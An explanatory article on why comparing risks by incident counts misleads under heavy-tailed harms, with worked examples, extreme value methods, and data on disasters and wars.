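# Why comparing risks by how often they occur misleads when harms have heavy tails

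## What does a comparison of risks by frequency measure?

Comparing risks by frequency means ranking sources of harm by how many incidents each one produces in a given period, usually a year. People do this because incidents are easy to count and the ranking is easy to explain. The method works well enough when harms are roughly equal in size, but it can fail when they have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large incidents can account for much of the total harm. Insurers and researchers who study natural disasters have long faced this problem, and it now affects attempts to rank the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) by counting incident reports.

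In a hypothetical region, buses had ten fatal crashes over ten years and one ferry sank. The bus crashes killed 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 12 people, 40 in all, and the sinking killed 120. Buses had ten times as many fatal incidents as ferries but a third as many deaths. Whether buses or ferries are the worse risk depends on what "worse" means, and people use the word for at least four different quantities.

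### Four quantities

The incident count is ten for buses and one for ferries. Such counts are used to estimate frequency, the expected number of incidents per year, and they depend on what the person counting accepts as an incident. EM-DAT, the international disaster database at the University of Louvain, includes an event if at least ten people died, at least 100 people were affected, a government declared an emergency or there was a call for international help. The count also depends on whether a disaster that spans several countries is treated as one event or several. Hurricane Melissa affected 7.6 million people, enough for fourth place among the disasters of 2025, but it is missing from the top ten by people affected in EM-DAT's annual review, *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026), because the list treats each country's share of a storm as a separate entry.

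Recorded deaths total 40 for buses and 120 for ferries. These figures describe past harm, and they would differ if harm were measured in injuries or money.

Expected harm is the long-run average harm per year:

expected harm = frequency × mean severity

Severity here means the harm done by one incident. The formula holds as long as the number of incidents in a year is unrelated to their severity. The bus record gives an estimate of 1 × 4 = 4 deaths a year, and the ferry record gives 0.1 × 120 = 12. The ferry estimate is unreliable because it comes from one event. If ferries sink once in forty years on average, their expected harm is 3 deaths a year and buses are worse. If they sink once in five years, it is 24. Assuming that sinkings are independent and occur at a constant rate, the probability of exactly one sinking in a decade is about 19% at the one-in-forty rate and 27% at the one-in-five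 rate, so the record hardly helps to choose between them.

Recorded harm can differ from expected harm even over a longer list of incidents. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an article in a journal of the Casualty Actuarial Society, simulates ten years with exactly ten losses in each. All the losses come from one moderately heavy-tailed distribution with a mean of 500, so the expected total is 5,000 a year. Although the number of losses was the same every year, the simulated totals ranged from 1,833 to 7,092. Their average after a hundred losses was about 3,835, which is 23% below the expected total.

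The remaining quantity is the chance of reaching a given severity, such as the chance that some accident next year kills 50 or more people. On the record above, that chance is roughly one in ten for ferries, while the record contains no such bus crash. This figure is more useful than an average to a hospital deciding how many emergency beds to keep. Actuaries distinguish the chance that a year's largest single loss reaches the threshold from the chance that the year's total does, since several medium losses can together reach it.

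Under the formula for expected harm, a source with one-tenth as many incidents as another still does more expected harm if its mean severity is more than ten times as great. Mean severities often differ by more than that. *The human cost of disasters*, a United Nations report based on EM-DAT data for 2000–2019, lists 3,254 floods that killed 104,614 people and 552 earthquakes (a category that includes tsunamis) that killed 721,318. Floods were about six times as frequent, but the average earthquake killed about 1,307 people, roughly 41 times as many as the average flood, which killed about 32.

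The conclusion that earthquakes are deadlier than floods depends on six events in the twenty-year record. Those six earthquakes caused about 656,500 of the deaths, and the other 546 killed fewer people than the floods did. The ranking also depends on what is counted. Floods accounted for 41% of all the people affected by disasters in those years and earthquakes for about 3%, so ranking the two by people affected gives the same order as ranking them by number of events.

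A year can also have a near-average number of disasters but far fewer deaths than average. EM-DAT recorded 358 disasters in 2025, 5% below the average for 2005–2024, but the 16,607 deaths were 71% below average. Late reporting of heatwave deaths explains some of the shortfall. The year also had no mega-disaster, an event that kills more than 100,000 people. In 2024 there were 16,753 deaths against an average of 65,566, which EM-DAT attributed mainly to the absence of mass disasters. An estimate of expected annual deaths based on those two years alone would be between a quarter and a third of the longer-term average.

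### Severity distributions, exceedance curves and return periods

A severity distribution describes what share of a source's incidents reach each size. Of the ten bus crashes, eight killed at least two people, three killed at least five and one killed twelve. The tail of the distribution is the end with the largest incidents.

Multiplying those shares by the frequency gives an exceedance curve, which shows how many times per year harm reaches or exceeds each level of severity. An analyst can draw one by hand by sorting the incidents by size, counting how many were at least as bad as each level, and dividing each count by the number of years. The return period for a level is the average time between incidents at or above it, which is one divided by their yearly frequency.

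| Deaths (at least) | Bus crashes in ten years | Bus crashes per year | Return period for buses | Ferry sinkings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1 year | 0.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 1.3 years | 0.1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.7 years | 0.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 2.5 years | 0.1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.3 | 3.3 years | 0.1 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.2 | 5 years | 0.1 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 years | 0.1 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | none on record | 0.1 |

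The incident count corresponds to the top row, which is the left-hand end of each curve. The height of the curve at a given severity gives the chance of exceeding that severity. Expected harm is the whole area under the curve. Adding up the yearly frequencies for at least one death, at least two, at least three and so on gives 4 for buses and 12 for ferries, which matches the formula. A comparison by frequency therefore uses only one point on each curve. The curves also cross. The bus curve is higher up to seven deaths, the two are level from eight to twelve, and only ferries have accidents with more than twelve.

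The United States Geological Survey's *100 year flood* defines a hundred-year flood as one with a 1% chance of happening in any given year. Two can therefore come in consecutive years, though the return period is easily misread as a fixed interval. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one is about 26%. Hydrologists estimate this annual chance from past data, preferably from many more than the minimum of ten years of record, and a single huge flood can shift the estimate.

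Ranking risks by frequency can give a very different order from ranking them by expected harm, as a table of hurricane losses in *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* shows. Category 1 hurricanes, the mildest, have a 4% chance per year and cost 1 million each. They are the most frequent of the five categories but contribute the least to the average annual loss, 40,000 out of 278,000. Category 5 hurricanes, the most violent, have a 0.3% chance per year, cost 15 million each, and contribute 45,000. Category 2 contributes the most, 90,000, so ranking by worst case would also give the wrong order.

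### Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk

The usual starting point for a fuller description is Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick were consultants who worked on the safety of nuclear plants. For them a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each possible answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the complete set of triplets:

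R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Sorting the scenarios by consequence and adding up their probabilities from the worst one downward produces a risk curve, also called an exceedance curve. Engineers who measure consequences in deaths call it an FN curve.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" and wanted "probability *and* consequence" instead. Multiplying the two can give a likely small loss the same value as an unlikely large one. In an example from *Risk Quantization by Magnitude and Propensity* (2021), a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.1 and a loss of 200 with probability 0.5 both have an expected value of 100. A household with savings of 300 could survive the loss of 200 but not the loss of 1,000. When there are many scenarios, the single figure no longer shows whether the risk consists of many small events or a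 few very large ones, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* points out.

Each simplification of the risk data loses information. Reducing the set of triplets to a curve removes the scenarios, so a reader can no longer tell which deaths came from ferries or what might have prevented them. Reducing the curve to its mean removes its shape. An incident count leaves out consequences entirely, except through the threshold that decides which incidents enter the database. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that two crossing curves can always be ranked by choosing a rule that turns each into a number. But they thought this lost a lot of information, and that it might be better to look at both curves and ask what the safer option would cost.

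Kaplan and Garrick thought even a single risk curve was too little, because the analyst is usually unsure where it lies. Their expanded definition replaces it with a family of curves, each with a stated level of confidence. It depends on distinguishing frequency, the measurable result of repeated trials, from probability, a degree of belief that can be stated even when there have been no trials. They also added a category for scenarios nobody has thought of, which a count leaves out. None of these scenarios has happened yet, which is evidence about how frequent they are. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how strong that evidence is.

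*Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) calls the triplet definition of risk too vague to support an analysis by itself, since most researchers take likelihood to be a probability and consequence to be a single number without explaining why. The flood and earthquake figures illustrate the problem, because their order depends on whether consequence means deaths or people affected, and the triplets do not specify which. Kaplan and Garrick did allow for several kinds of damage at once, by replacing the curve with a surface, but someone still has to decide how much each kind matters. This is a reason to state the unit before comparing risks, but not to go back to counts, which leave the same choice open.

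### When is a count a fair proxy for expected harm?

If two sources have the same mean severity, the ratio of their frequencies equals the ratio of their expected harms, so counting is enough to compare those harms. Similar severity distributions guarantee this and also make the chances of exceeding any given severity comparable. Motor insurance comes close when an insurer compares drivers within one class, with similar cars and cover. Counts have other uses too. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open actuarial textbook, notes that an insurer looking only at amounts paid would be indifferent between two claims of 100 and one of 200. Insurers still track the number of claims, partly because handling claims costs money and partly because deductibles and policy limits apply to each occurrence.

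The count must also be a good estimate of frequency, which requires a long enough record. For independent incidents at a steady rate, the typical error of a count is its square root, so the error is about 10% for a hundred incidents, about 32% for ten, and as large as the count itself for one, as with the ferry in the invented region.

The events must also be independent, a condition that easily fails when people are trying to cause harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply Kaplan and Garrick's triplets to AI and give the example of phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to steal passwords. An attacker whose first hundred attempts fail learns from them before making the next. A model that treats every attempt as an independent draw from the same distribution will therefore underestimate the chance of an eventual success.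 They also note that there is little historical data of any kind on AI, so the requirement of a long record is not met either.

Counting incidents can mislead in three ways. First, one incident from a rare source can do more harm than hundreds from a common one. Second, incidents can be correlated, which changes the odds of a disastrous year but not the long-run average. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* notes that catastrophe modellers can therefore add up average annual losses from different perils but must recalculate the exceedance curve for the combination. Third, the record may be too short to include the worst events a source can produce.

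## How do heavy tails change what a count tells you?

Anyone who ranks harms by count must assume something about how large the incidents are. That assumption is safer when the tail of the severity distribution falls quickly. Risk analysts often model severity with an exponential, lognormal or Pareto distribution, whose tails fall at very different rates.

### Exponential, lognormal and Pareto severities

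Under an exponential distribution with mean μ, the chance that an incident exceeds *x* is

P(X > x) = e^(−x/μ)

If harm follows an exponential distribution, each extra unit of harm reduces the chance of a larger incident by the same proportion. With a mean of 1, about 37% of incidents exceed 1, 14% exceed 2 and 5% exceed 3. Incidents that exceed 10 average 11, because the expected excess over any level equals the mean.

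Severity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. This happens when many independent factors multiply one another. The damage from a fire, for example, might depend on the wind and on the delay before firefighters arrive, each of which scales the loss up or down. When σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is 2, the mean is 7.4 times the median, and the largest 2.3% of incidents account for half of the expected harm.

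The Pareto distribution takes its name from Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist who studied the concentration of wealth. Its formula is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x ≥ m

where *m* is the smallest possible severity and α (alpha) is the tail index. Doubling *x* divides the chance by 2^α, whether *x* is ten or ten million. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, calls this property scale invariance and notes that only Pareto distributions have it exactly. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the exceedance curve is a straight line with slope −α, so a smaller alpha means a flatter line and a heavier tail. Some papers report the exponent of the density instead, which is alpha plus one.

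The table compares three distributions that all have a mean of 2. The lognormal has a σ of 1, and the Pareto has a minimum of 1 and an α of 2.

| Severity exceeded | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 148 | 1 in 57 | 1 in 100 |
| 20 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 395 | 1 in 400 |
| 100 | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ | 1 in 195,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10²¹⁷ | 1 in 106 billion | 1 in 1 million |

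An incident at least 50 times the mean is effectively impossible under the exponential distribution, but under the Pareto it happens once in 10,000 incidents. The lognormal and the Pareto give nearly the same chance of an incident at least 20 times the mean, but at 1,000 times the mean their chances differ by a factor of about 100,000. A record of a few hundred incidents would therefore be little help in telling which of the two describes the extreme tail.

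A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so the lognormal and the Pareto have heavy tails and the exponential does not. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives a test based on a high level x. If the tail is thin, two incidents in a row above x are more likely than one above 2x, and the reverse is true if the tail is heavy. The two chances are equal for an exponential with mean μ, because the chance of one incident above x is e^(−x/μ), and squaring it gives e^(−2x/μ), the chance of one above 2x.

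### When the variance and the mean become infinite

The mean of a severity distribution is the area under its curve of P(X > x). For a Pareto distribution this area is *m* + *m*/(α − 1), which simplifies to

mean = αm/(α − 1), for α > 1

With a minimum of 1, the mean is α/(α − 1). It is 1.5 when α is 3, 6 when α is 1.2, and 11 when α is 1.1. When α is near 1, a small error in α changes the expected harm a lot, and estimates of α from data usually have sizeable errors.

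When alpha is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. If alpha is exactly 1, every doubling adds the same area under the curve. The stretch from 10 to 20 adds as much as the stretch from 1,000 to 2,000, so the total grows without limit. Simple calculations can produce such distributions. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, point out that dividing 1 by a number picked uniformly between 0 and 1 gives a result with an infinite mean. That result follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an alpha of 1.

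The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is infinite when alpha is 2 or less. For larger values it is

variance = αm²/((α − 1)²(α − 2))

Infinite variance makes the mean hard to estimate from a record. *The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009), a paper on disaster insurance, describes a hypothetical insurer that estimates flood risk in Dade County, Florida, by dividing past claims by the number of policies. If alpha is 2 or less, this average also has infinite variance, no matter how many years of claims it includes. If alpha is 1 or less, the average of any record is still finite, but it tends to rise as the record gets longer.

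When the variance is finite, the typical error of an average shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of incidents, so halving the error takes four times as many incidents. When α is between 1 and 2, the error shrinks more slowly. The generalised central limit theorem, which Wierman sets out, implies that it shrinks in proportion to n^(−(α−1)/α), where n is the number of incidents. If α is 1.1, the exponent is −1/11, so halving the error takes 2¹¹, or 2,048, times as many incidents.

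Estimates from real losses are often this low. Chen and Wang collected published tail indices of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber losses. For banks' operational losses, which come from causes such as fraud and failed systems, the estimates ranged from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six were below 1, though only two were significantly below it at the 95% level. Returns on financial assets have lighter tails, typically with a finite mean and an infinite fourth or fifth moment (the average of the fourth or fifth power).

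Real harm cannot be infinite, since the world contains a limited number of people and a limited amount of money. Chen and Wang accept this but defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the data better, and because the average of a finite record may show no sign of stabilizing as the record grows. An analyst can restore a finite mean by capping severity, but the result may then depend heavily on where the cap is set. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) reviews several of the same cases and acknowledges that nobody can be sure an infinite-mean model generated any real dataset. Even if the mean is finite, though, the average of the record may be a poor guide to expected harm when ranking risks.

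### Why one event usually explains a very bad total

Heavy tails also change how a bad year comes about. Wierman imagines a class of 50 students whose heights add up to about 300 feet and who have 1,025,000 Instagram followers between them. The total height is probably large because many of the students are a little over six feet tall, while the follower count is probably large because one student is a celebrity with about a million. Wierman calls the first pattern the "conspiracy principle", since many slightly large values must combine, and the second the "catastrophe principle".

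The mathematical form of the catastrophe principle concerns subexponential distributions, which include most of the heavy-tailed distributions that analysts use. Goldie and Klüppelberg, in *Subexponential Distributions*, define them by comparing the sum of several independent losses from the same distribution with the largest of those losses:

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) / P(max(X₁, …, Xₙ) > x) → 1 as x → ∞

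The chance that total losses exceed a high enough threshold is almost the same as the chance that one loss exceeds it on its own. *The principle of a single big jump* (Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary, 2005) uses its title as the name for this idea and notes that it covers lognormal as well as Pareto-type severities, so it does not require an infinite mean or variance.

Suppose two independent losses, each with a mean of 1, add up to 10. If their tail is lighter than exponential, each loss was most likely about 5. If it is heavier, one was probably close to 10 and the other close to 0. The change happens at the exponential tail, where every split is equally likely.

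The number of incidents in a year is itself random, and Goldie and Klüppelberg give a version of the result for that case:

P(yearly total > x) ≈ frequency × P(X > x), for large x

The count still matters, because doubling the frequency doubles the chance of a catastrophic year. But how severity is distributed can matter far more. In the comparison of distributions with a mean of 2, replacing the lognormal with the Pareto made an incident above 1,000 about 100,000 times as likely, and no plausible difference in frequency would offset that.

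Goldie and Klüppelberg also describe how an insurer goes bankrupt. The insurer starts with a reserve, collects premiums at a steady rate and pays claims as they arrive. When claims have light tails, the reserve drains away over a period in which claims behave as though their underlying distribution had become worse. When claims are subexponential, business looks normal until one large claim exhausts the reserve. Someone watching the number of claims might notice the first kind of ruin in advance but would have very little chance of noticing the second.

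A heavy-tailed source can look calmer than a light-tailed one. Under a normal distribution, 68% of observations fall within one standard deviation of the mean. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* reports that this share rises to between 75% and 95% with fat tails like those seen in financial markets. Moderate departures from the mean become rarer while very large ones become more common, so most periods are uneventful.

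The single-big-jump property applies only to sufficiently large totals, so we can't assume it holds in an ordinary bad year. It also assumes independent losses, and *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) shows that it can fail when losses are strongly dependent. For instance, if two losses are always equal, each contributes half of any total. One dominant loss also doesn't prove that a distribution has a heavy tail, since *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) finds that the same pattern can occur in distributions that aren't heavy-tailed.

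### A worked example

Source A produces 1,000 incidents a year, with exponential severity and a mean of 1. Source B produces 100 a year, with Pareto severity, a minimum of 1 and an alpha of 1.1, which gives a mean of 11. The unit could be deaths or millions of dollars. All the incidents are independent, and both frequencies stay constant. The expected harm is:

- A: 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 a year
- B: 100 × 11 = 1,100 a year

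By count, A is ten times as bad as B. By expected harm, B is 10% worse.

We find the single loss *x* that each source reaches or exceeds once in 100 years by setting frequency × P(X > x) equal to 0.01. For A, 1,000 × e^(−x) = 0.01, so *x* is the natural logarithm of 100,000, or about 11.5. For B, 100 × x^(−1.1) = 0.01, so *x* is 10,000^(1/1.1), or about 4,300. The same method gives the losses for the other return periods.

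| Return period | Single loss from A | Single loss from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.9 | 66 |
| 10 years | 9.2 | 530 |
| 100 years | 11.5 | 4,300 |
| 1,000 years | 13.8 | 35,000 |

A tenfold increase in the return period adds 2.3 to A's loss but multiplies B's by about eight. The table also shows that A's frequency has little effect on the size of its worst incidents. If A produced 10,000 incidents a year, its hundred-year loss would rise only from 11.5 to 13.8.

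The two sources also have bad years for different reasons. A's total varies by only about 45 around its mean of 1,000, and it reaches 1,200 about once in 100,000 years. In such a year, A would probably have about 1,095 incidents averaging about 1.095 each, none of them unusually large. B's total exceeds 10,000 about once in 240 years, and in most of those years a single incident exceeds 10,000 by itself.

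Large incidents account for much of B's expected harm. For a Pareto distribution with an alpha above 1, the share that comes from incidents above *x* is

share = (m/x)^(α − 1)

For B, incidents above 1,000 account for 1,000^(−0.1), or 50%, of expected harm. They make up roughly one incident in 2,000 and occur 100 × 1,000^(−1.1), or 0.05, times a year, which is once in 20 years. Their expected size is 11,000.

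Over ten years the expected number of these incidents is about 0.5, so the chance of having none is e^(−0.5), or 61%. In a decade without one, B's recorded harm averages about 550 a year, roughly half of A's. The record looks reliable even though half of B's expected harm is missing from it. It contains about a thousand incidents, enough to estimate B's frequency to within about 3%, and the yearly average typically varies by only about 80 across such decades.

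B usually looks less harmful than A even in a decade when it has one incident above 1,000. The median size of such an incident is about 1,900, which adds only 190 a year to a ten-year average. B's average exceeds A's in only about one decade in nine, so an analyst with ten years of data would usually conclude, wrongly, that A is the more harmful source.

| Measure | A | B | Worse source |
|---|---|---|---|
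| Incidents per year | 1,000 | 100 | A, 10 times |
| Expected harm per year | 1,000 | 1,100 | B, 1.1 times |
| Recorded harm per year in a decade with no incident above 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 550 | A, 1.8 times |
| Single loss once in 100 years | 11.5 | 4,300 | B, about 375 times |

Here A looks worse by both the count and the record, which could give an analyst false confidence. The match adds little evidence because both come from the same ten years, which contain mostly small incidents.

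### What changes with a lighter tail?

If B keeps its minimum of 1 but has an alpha of 3, its mean severity falls from 11 to 1.5. Its expected harm is then 150 a year, and A is worse by both count and expected harm. B's hundred-year loss falls to about 22, but this is still nearly twice A's.

That version changes both the tail and the mean. To isolate the effect of the tail, the next table keeps B at 100 incidents a year with a mean severity of 11, so its expected harm stays at 1,100. With an alpha of 3, the minimum severity must be about 7.3. The lognormal version has a σ of 2.

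| Severity | Single loss once in 100 years | Half of expected harm comes from incidents above | Frequency of those incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, exponential | 11.5 | 1.7 | 187 a year |
| B, Pareto, alpha 3 | 158 | 10.4 | 35 a year |
| B, lognormal, σ of 2 | 2,500 | 81 | 2.3 a year |
| B, Pareto, alpha 1.1 | 4,300 | 1,024 | once in 20 years |

With an alpha of 3, the incidents that do half the harm happen 35 times a year, so ten years of data contain hundreds of them. The ten-year average would typically be within about 40 of the true 1,100 and would correctly show B as worse than A about 99% of the time. Counting incidents would still make A look worse, since A has ten times as many. But anyone who added up the harm would discover the mistake, which is much harder when alpha is 1.1.

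The lognormal version is an intermediate case. Its hundred-year loss is more than half that of the Pareto with an alpha of 1.1, but the incidents that do half its expected harm come about twice a year. A ten-year record would contain about 23 of them, enough for a rough estimate of the mean. The typical error would be about 260 a year, while the true difference between A and B is only 100, so someone using that record could easily rank them wrongly.

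Kousky and Cooke suggest looking for such differences in data by combining losses at random into groups and checking whether the group totals have a thinner tail. In their simulations, adding losses in groups of ten removed most of the heavy-tailed appearance when alpha was 3, but when alpha was 1, even totals of fifty looked much like the original losses. They then applied the test to American insurance payments by county for 1980–2006. The tail of crop-loss payments became thinner in groups of ten, but the tail of flood claims, adjusted for local income, did not thin much even in groups of fifty. A long-run average is therefore likely to be a better guide to crop losses than to flood losses.

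The unit of harm can also determine whether a tail is heavy. For deaths from natural disasters in American counties between 1995 and 2007, Kousky and Cooke found a very heavy tail in deaths per county but no such tail in deaths per resident. The largest death tolls came from disasters that struck populous counties, rather than from disasters unusually deadly for the people exposed to them. The heavy tail therefore affects an emergency planner preparing for total deaths, but not a resident estimating their own risk.

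## Why do past records understate rare, large harms?

The record of a heavy-tailed source of harm usually makes it look less harmful than it is, because most records contain too few of the largest incidents. If the true mean is finite, the average across a great many separate records would be close to it. But the few records that include an enormous incident have averages far above the true mean, so most of the others have averages below it.

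In the worked example, source B had 100 incidents a year and an alpha of 1.1. Most of its ten-year records contained none of the very large incidents that account for half of its expected harm.

A longer record of heavy-tailed harms does not reduce the chance that the next worst case will be at least twice as bad as the current one, according to *Fat Tails and Tail Dependence*, a one-page summary of research by the risk analyst Roger Cooke and colleagues. When an incident from source B breaks the record, the chance that it is at least double the old record is 2^(−1.1), or 47%, whether the old record was 100 or 100,000. In contrast, source A has exponential severities and a worst incident of about 9.6 in a typical decade. The chance that its next record is at least double that is about 1 in 14,000.

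### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates the chance of events larger than any on record. Its oldest method, block maxima, divides the record into equal periods, usually years, and keeps only the largest event in each. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) mentions its use in the Netherlands, where engineers deciding how high to build dykes needed to know about the highest sea levels, not the average.

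By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, the distribution of the rescaled maximum can settle into only three forms as the periods get longer. If incidents arrive independently at a constant rate, the chance that A's worst incident in a year is below *x* is e^(−1000e^(−x)), which has the Gumbel form. For B the chance is e^(−100x^(−1.1)), which has the Fréchet form that power-law tails produce. The Weibull form arises only when severity has a finite maximum. Lognormal severities also lead to the Gumbel form despite their heavy tail, but they approach it slowly.

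Block maxima waste data. Ten years of B's record shrink to ten numbers, and a year with two disasters contributes only the worse one. Analysts therefore often use every incident above a high threshold *u*. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the 1970s, covers this case. For a large class of distributions, the amount by which incidents exceed a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

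P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ (xi) the shape. When ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law with an alpha of 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite if ξ is 1 or more. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ), and when ξ is negative, severity has a maximum. The analyst needs to know how often incidents pass the threshold but can ignore the shape of the distribution below it.

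For B, ξ is 1/1.1, or 0.91, at every threshold, while σ grows in proportion to the threshold. If the estimate of ξ from real data keeps changing as the threshold rises, either the threshold is still too low or the tail is not a power law.

If the threshold is too low, the theorem's approximation is poor and ordinary incidents bias the estimate of ξ. Raising the threshold reduces this bias but leaves fewer incidents, and with only a handful the estimate is mostly noise.

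Analysts often use a mean-excess plot to choose the threshold. It shows the average amount by which incidents above each level exceed that level, and analysts put the threshold where the plot becomes straight. For A, the true curve is flat at 1. For B, it is a rising line, because incidents above *u* exceed it by an average of *u*/(α − 1), or 10*u*.

Kousky and Cooke concluded that nobody can measure how heavy a tail is by looking at a mean-excess plot. They drew these plots from 1,000 evenly spaced percentiles of Pareto distributions, so the samples had no random noise. With an alpha of 2, the plot should have been a straight line with a slope of 1, but it was not straight. With an alpha of 1, the true slope is infinite, which no finite sample can show.

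The Hill estimator gives an estimate of the tail exponent α. If severities above a threshold *u* follow a Pareto distribution, then ln(*x*/*u*), where *x* is the severity of an incident, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/α. The analyst therefore averages ln(*x*/*u*) over the incidents above the threshold and takes the reciprocal. For example, if four incidents above a threshold of 100 have severities of 150, 220, 400 and 2,000, the average logarithm is 1.39 and the estimate of α is 0.72.

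If the largest incident had been 20,000, the estimate would have fallen by less than a third, to 0.51, while the plain average of the four severities would have risen from about 690 to about 5,200. This is why *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* recommends estimating the tail first and calculating the mean from it.

A Hill plot shows the estimate at many thresholds, and the analyst looks for a stretch where it stays level, but often there isn't one. Kousky and Cooke made a Hill plot of inflation-adjusted property damage from US natural disasters between 1960 and 2007. They could not tell from the plot whether the damage had an infinite mean or only an infinite variance.

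### How precisely can the tail of B be estimated?

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 incidents from B and knows that they follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1. The typical error of the Hill estimate is alpha divided by the square root of the number of incidents, here 1.1/√1000, or about 0.035. If the estimate equals the true value of 1.1, the 95% interval runs from about 1.03 to 1.17, which is narrow for alpha but still leaves expected harm very uncertain.

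| Alpha | Mean severity of B | Expected harm of B per year | Worse source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.032 (low end) | 32 | 3,200 | B |
| 1.100 (estimate) | 11 | 1,100 | B |
| 1.168 (high end) | 6.9 | 700 | A |

A's expected harm is 1,000 a year, so we can't tell from the interval which risk is worse. B is worse only if its alpha is below 1.111. Distinguishing an alpha of 1.1 from one of 1.111 with the same confidence would take about 38,000 incidents, or 380 years of data.

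In practice, analysts rarely know that the Pareto formula holds down to the smallest incidents, so they discard most of the record. An estimate from the largest 100 incidents would have an interval of about 0.88 to 1.32, which includes values that make the mean infinite. Extreme value theory therefore does not settle the ranking of A and B, but unlike the ten-year average, it shows that the ranking is uncertain.

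### The size of wars

Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, report 191 civil wars and 38 interstate wars after 1946, based on the Correlates of War database. Civil wars were five times as frequent, but they killed an average of 20,858 people in battle, compared with 93,334 for interstate wars. Multiplying the counts by these averages gives about 4.0 million battle deaths in civil wars and 3.5 million in interstate wars, so the totals were similar despite the difference in frequency.

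Clauset and colleagues also studied how wars become so large. Using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008, they divided each year's toll by the previous year's. In civil wars the most common result was no change, partly because the database spreads totals evenly over years. Otherwise the changes varied enormously, and deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold or even a hundredfold in a year as to fall by the same factor. Simulations that included this escalation reproduced the historical range of war sizes, while those without it produced too few large wars. A war's early death toll is therefore a poor guide to its final one. Very large civil wars, however, tended to de-escalate, which helps explain why they usually stay smaller than the largest interstate wars.

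Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, estimated the tail over a much longer period, using 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. They also included mass killings under Stalin and Mao. For the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, they estimated a ξ of 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12, which corresponds to an alpha of about 0.67 and an infinite mean.

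Since a war cannot kill more people than exist, Cirillo and Taleb transformed each death toll *y* before fitting the tail:

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

*L* is the threshold and *H* is the world population, which they set at 7.2 billion. The formula hardly alters the tolls of real wars. Their figure of 73 million for the Second World War becomes about 73.4 million. But the toll of a war that killed 99% of humanity would become 33 billion. The transformed variable has no upper limit, so they could fit a generalised Pareto distribution to it and then convert the result back into a finite mean for actual deaths. They call this the "shadow mean" because it includes wars that the record does not contain.

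For this calculation, they rescaled past death tolls to today's world population. Among conflicts with at least 145,000 rescaled deaths, the shadow mean was 36.9 million deaths and the recorded mean was 17.7 million. The ratio was 2.1 at that threshold and ranged from 1.9 to 2.9 at others. A later version in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* puts the true mean at at least three times the recorded mean.

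Cirillo and Taleb tested whether bad historical data could explain the heavy tail. In each of 100,000 trials, they randomly removed up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold, and the estimate still implied an infinite mean in more than 99% of cases. This is good evidence that the tail is very heavy. The shadow mean is less certain because it depends on the power law continuing far beyond the data. On the fitted curve, roughly 60% of the shadow mean comes from wars that would kill a larger share of humanity than any on record.

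### Has war declined?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that many forms of violence had declined over the centuries. His evidence included the "Long Peace", the historian John Gaddis's name for the absence of war between the great powers after 1945. Taleb called this a statistical illusion, and his *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)* describes the apparent drop after 1945 as the kind of illusion that follows any very large event.

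Cirillo and Taleb's waiting times support this objection. Conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, with large variation. At a constant rate, the chance of sixty years without one is about 52%. After rescaling for population, the average gap was only 35 years, which lowers the chance to about 18%. Neither chance is low enough to demonstrate a change. Cirillo and Taleb wrote that the data were neither for nor against a structural change in violence.

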